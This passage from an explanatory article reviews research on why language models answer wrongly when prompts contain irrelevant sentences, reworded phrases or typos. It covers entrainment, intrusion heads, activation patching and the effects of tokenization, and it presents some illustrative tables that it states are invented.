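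The river sentence shows that length does little harm, and the bus sentence shows that stray numbers do little harm either. Removing the numbers from the distractor restores most of the correct answers, even though the sentence is still about ages. The damage therefore comes from numbers that are related in a way the model can use in a calculation. If the bus sentence had also lowered the score to 7, stray numbers alone could have explained the failure.

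The differences among the first four rows could easily be chance, but the gap between 18 and 7 is too large to be chance. The result applies to only one problem, so the tester should repeat the comparison on a random sample of the failures.

### A worked example with swapped words

Now suppose a variant replaces "six years older than Claire" with "six years Claire's senior" and "now" with "currently", and the model often answers 12. To find out which swap is responsible, the tester undoes one at a time. These counts are also invented.

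| | "now" | "currently" |
|---|---|---|
| "six years older than Claire" | 20 out of 20 | 19 out of 20 |
| "six years Claire's senior" | 9 out of 20 | 8 out of 20 |

Restoring "older than" raises the score from 8 to 19, while restoring "now" raises it only to 9, so "senior" is the cause. If restoring either one alone had not helped but restoring both had, the cause would have been the combination.

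The tester can then ask a shorter question: "Jessica is six years Claire's senior. Who is older?" A model that gets this wrong doesn't understand the phrase, while one that always gets it right understands the phrase but fails to apply it in the longer problem. If a variant has many swapped words, the tester can find the harmful one faster by restoring half of them at a time. The tester should then confirm the result with new answers from the model, since a word may have seemed worst in the first few runs by chance.

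### Wrong path or wrong arithmetic

On GSM-DC, a program can sort some failures by cause. Besides step accuracy, Yang and colleagues report path accuracy, the share of solutions that use the right quantities, whether or not the arithmetic is correct. Subtracting step accuracy from path accuracy gives the share of solutions that used the right quantities but miscalculated.

Llama-3.2-1B was trained on problems without distractors and tested on problems with them. On problems of up to 15 steps, it found the right path 41.3% of the time and got every step right 35.9% of the time. It therefore took a wrong path on 58.7% of these problems and failed on another 5.4% because of arithmetic, so about nine in ten failures involved choosing the wrong quantities. On longer problems, the rates for finding the right path and getting every step right were almost identical.

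Training on problems with distractors raised path accuracy to 74.7% and step accuracy to 73.2%, which reduced the gap between them to 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues infer that irrelevant text disrupts arithmetic as well as the choice of path. The evidence for their claim about arithmetic is weaker because it compares models trained differently. Comparing one model's gap on problems with and without distractors would test that claim directly.

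### Why irrelevant words become more likely

One possible reason for using an irrelevant number is that the number is in the prompt at all. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared, whether or not it matters to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. The score, known as a logit, determines how likely the model is to produce that token next, and the effect is the change in it:

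Δ = logit(token, with the added text) − logit(token, without it)

The researchers put short texts before factual questions and tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Even one random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, became more likely as an answer. The tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, which could rise 10- to 100-fold.

A random word that becomes 100 times as likely may still be very unlikely. The increase is more likely to cause an error when the word was already a plausible answer. For example, the single word "Asia" could distract Llama-3.1-8B when it was asked which continent Greece is in. An extra number in a word problem is also a plausible answer, though the study didn't test arithmetic problems.

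To find the source of the effect, Niu and colleagues switched off some of the model's attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of these heads, and an automatic search found 36 whose removal suppressed entrainment in questions about capital cities. With added text, the distracting token ranked about 38th on average among possible next tokens. Switching off the 36 heads moved it down to about 1,290th, close to its rank of 1,757th without added text.

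This intervention is good evidence that the heads contribute to entrainment, but not that they cause wrong answers, because the correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in every condition. The heads also varied by type of fact, with between 30 and 110 for each, so there is no single set to switch off.

The effect of model size depends on the added text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. It fitted *E* = *aN*^*b*, where *E* is the increase in the logit and *N* is the number of parameters.

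| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | *b* | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Random word: "Calculator." | +0.22 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The sentences are examples, and the numbers are averages over many facts. Larger models resisted false answers better but were more likely to repeat random words, and a second family of models showed the same pattern. True but irrelevant statements had a small positive exponent of 0.09.

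Even in the largest model, a false answer had more effect than a random word. Raising a token's logit by 1.97 makes it about seven times as likely relative to tokens whose logits stay the same, but this rarely changes the model's answer if the token is as unlikely as "Calculator". So the result doesn't imply that larger models answer more questions incorrectly. Sun and colleagues found that small models lost the most accuracy when arithmetic problems contained stray sentences.

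### The Intrusion Pathway

Entrainment explains why an irrelevant word gains support, but not why the correct answer loses it. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence suggests no other capital. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated this loss in a study from November 2026. They gave each attention head a score:

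score = average of [attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's support for the correct answer]

The fall counts as zero if support for the correct answer rises. The researchers call the highest-scoring units intrusion heads. These heads add content from the irrelevant text, but that content does little to lower support for the correct answer directly. Most of the support is lost because the heads carry less of the useful information from the question.

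The researchers then tried two interventions. The first stopped about ten heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the added context when the model produced each token. They chose these heads once for each model, using simple factual questions, and left out heads that help the model use relevant text. The second intervention replaced the model's internal state at the last token with the state from a run without the distractor. They measured how much of the lost accuracy each one restored:

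recovery = (accuracy after intervention − accuracy with distractor) / (accuracy without distractor − accuracy with distractor)

| Test | Blocking about ten heads | Replacing the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

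On GSM-IC, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 64% to 47% with the distractor. Blocking the heads raised it to 59%, recovering 12 of the 17 lost points. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 66% to 38% with the distractor and rose to 51% when the heads were blocked.

The average may be slightly too high. The detailed accuracies for PubMedQA give a recovery of 45.3%, not 63.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. That is still a large effect for such a small intervention. The researchers identified the heads on a different task, so they didn't pick them for fixing these answers.

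The 97.6% figure shows that a distractor-free state can restore the answer, but not where the failure began. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers replaced the state at layer 30 of 32. So little processing remains after that layer that the replacement comes close to giving the model its answer from the undistracted run.

Blocking heads is better evidence about the cause because it gives the model no information from an undistracted run. It is not yet a practical repair, because someone has to specify which text the heads should ignore. When useful and irrelevant text appeared together and the researchers blocked a similar set of heads from attending to both, the correct answer became less likely in three of five models.

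Intrusion heads and entrainment heads seem to be different. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This is weak evidence on its own, since two random sets of these sizes would have no overlap about half the time. The heads' positions are stronger evidence, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the model's layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

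### Inside models that fail on changed wording

Han and colleagues looked for the source of failures that followed a change to a name or number format. They first used a technique called the logit lens, which turns the internal state at each layer into a guess at the next token. When the answer flipped, the guesses for the original and altered questions diverged earlier than when it stayed the same. In Mistral-7B, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average for flipped answers and 11.6 for the rest. This is a fairly weak correlation. Their best measure of how differences grew between layers scored 0.679 at predicting flips, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

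Han and colleagues then tried activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from the original question into its run on the altered one. They patched the tokens that differed, one layer at a time, in 60 failures per model. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded that the failures had a local source in Llama but were spread throughout the other two models.

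The result for Llama is useful evidence, but the other two are harder to interpret. Patching every changed token at the first layer should come close to restoring the original wording, which the model answered correctly. A recovery rate of zero may therefore mean that the patch misaligned the two texts, which are difficult to align when "$5" becomes "5 dollars". If some flips came from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse, the internal analysis would also be tracing a difference in format.

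Switching off a component can also mislead. For 29 of Qwen's 60 wrong answers, there was at least one layer where removing the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, restored the correct answer. With 28 layers to try, any disturbance might have corrected some answers that were nearly right. Testing random changes of the same size would show how many. More general repairs worked less well. Adding a fixed correction to the internal state fixed 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's.

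In an August 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation for why typos make models fail. A misspelling can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, which then attract a large share of the model's attention. In one GSM8K problem, typos increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and 67% of the attention in the layers examined went to the pieces of misspelled words. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from the correct 14 to 4.

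The amount of attention diverted doesn't reliably predict how far accuracy will fall. In Llama-3.1-8B, typos diverted more attention on BoolQ's reading questions than on GSM8K, yet GSM8K accuracy fell much further. Once the researchers accounted for whether a typo had altered a number, the share of attention diverted no longer predicted which answers would flip.

They therefore restored the original attention pattern, the original token content, or both, in a design much like the table for "senior" and "currently". These are the shares of lost GSM8K accuracy that returned, with 100 questions per model:

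| What they restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than with the typos alone. Directing attention to the right places doesn't help if the tokens there are still wrong. Restoring both the attention and the tokens helped in three models, while Qwen's result was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. But some of the typos changed digits, so restoring the tokens sometimes restored the original problem, and part of the recovery may have come from undoing that change rather than from correcting a misreading.

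The number of broken tokens alone doesn't explain the failures either. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B questions with the kind of errors text-scanning software makes, such as confusing similar-looking characters. These errors created more new token pieces than swapped letters did, but GSM8K accuracy was 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters, compared with 95% on the original text. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar pieces cause the harm. Replacing words with ones that sound alike broke no tokens and left accuracy at 93%. This account therefore explains failures on misspellings better than failures on near-synonyms, which are often familiar words that stay intact.

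In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced six kinds of input change through the layers of small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. The damage looked different depending on how it was measured. Replacing 30% of GPT-2's input with random tokens or random words changed its output text by almost the same amount (0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1). But its prediction error rose from 3.92 to 8.57 with random tokens and only to 7.38 with random words. Synonyms raised it to 5.43.

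Chan and colleagues also restored one attention head at a time. Restoring heads that tend strongly to copy tokens usually recovered more of the lost prediction quality, with a correlation of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. They warn that this doesn't show that copying is responsible, since these heads may simply have more influence on the output. The test used ordinary passages with no question to answer, so it shows how a disturbance spreads but not why a model gives a wrong answer.

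### One weakness or several

Both designs can draw a model's attention to the wrong tokens. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to distractors in arithmetic problems when it answered incorrectly. Broken tokens similarly attracted attention in the typing-error study. But the extra attention could be a result of the failure rather than its cause, because a model that is already failing to solve a problem may keep attending to the distractor.

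Reducing attention to the unusual text has opposite effects in the two designs, so similar failures can have different causes. Blocking attention to a distractor in a few heads restored about half of the lost accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to unusual tokens in misspelled questions, Llama-3.1-8B did even worse, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. This is probably because a distractor contains nothing the model needs, while a misspelled word may be the only source of a necessary fact.

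The comparison isn't exact, since one study blocked a few selected heads and the other reduced attention much more broadly. Blocking too many heads also helped less with distractors, and blocking 20 recovered only 30.5% of the loss on average. Still, the evidence favours several weaknesses over one. Even within insertion tests, repeating an irrelevant word and losing support for the correct answer seem to involve different heads. A direct test would be to find the intrusion heads in one model, then block or restore those heads on audited distractors and audited rewordings of the same questions.

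The cause of failure may also differ in larger models. Typos involving neighbouring keys lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score by 18 points but Llama-3.3-70B's by only one, while swapped letters lowered their scores by 28 and 13 points. The Intrusion Pathway study tested head-blocking only on models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on closed models such as GPT-5.4 because they can't access the models' internals, but they can still remove a number from a distractor or restore a swapped word and check whether the model gets the right answer again.
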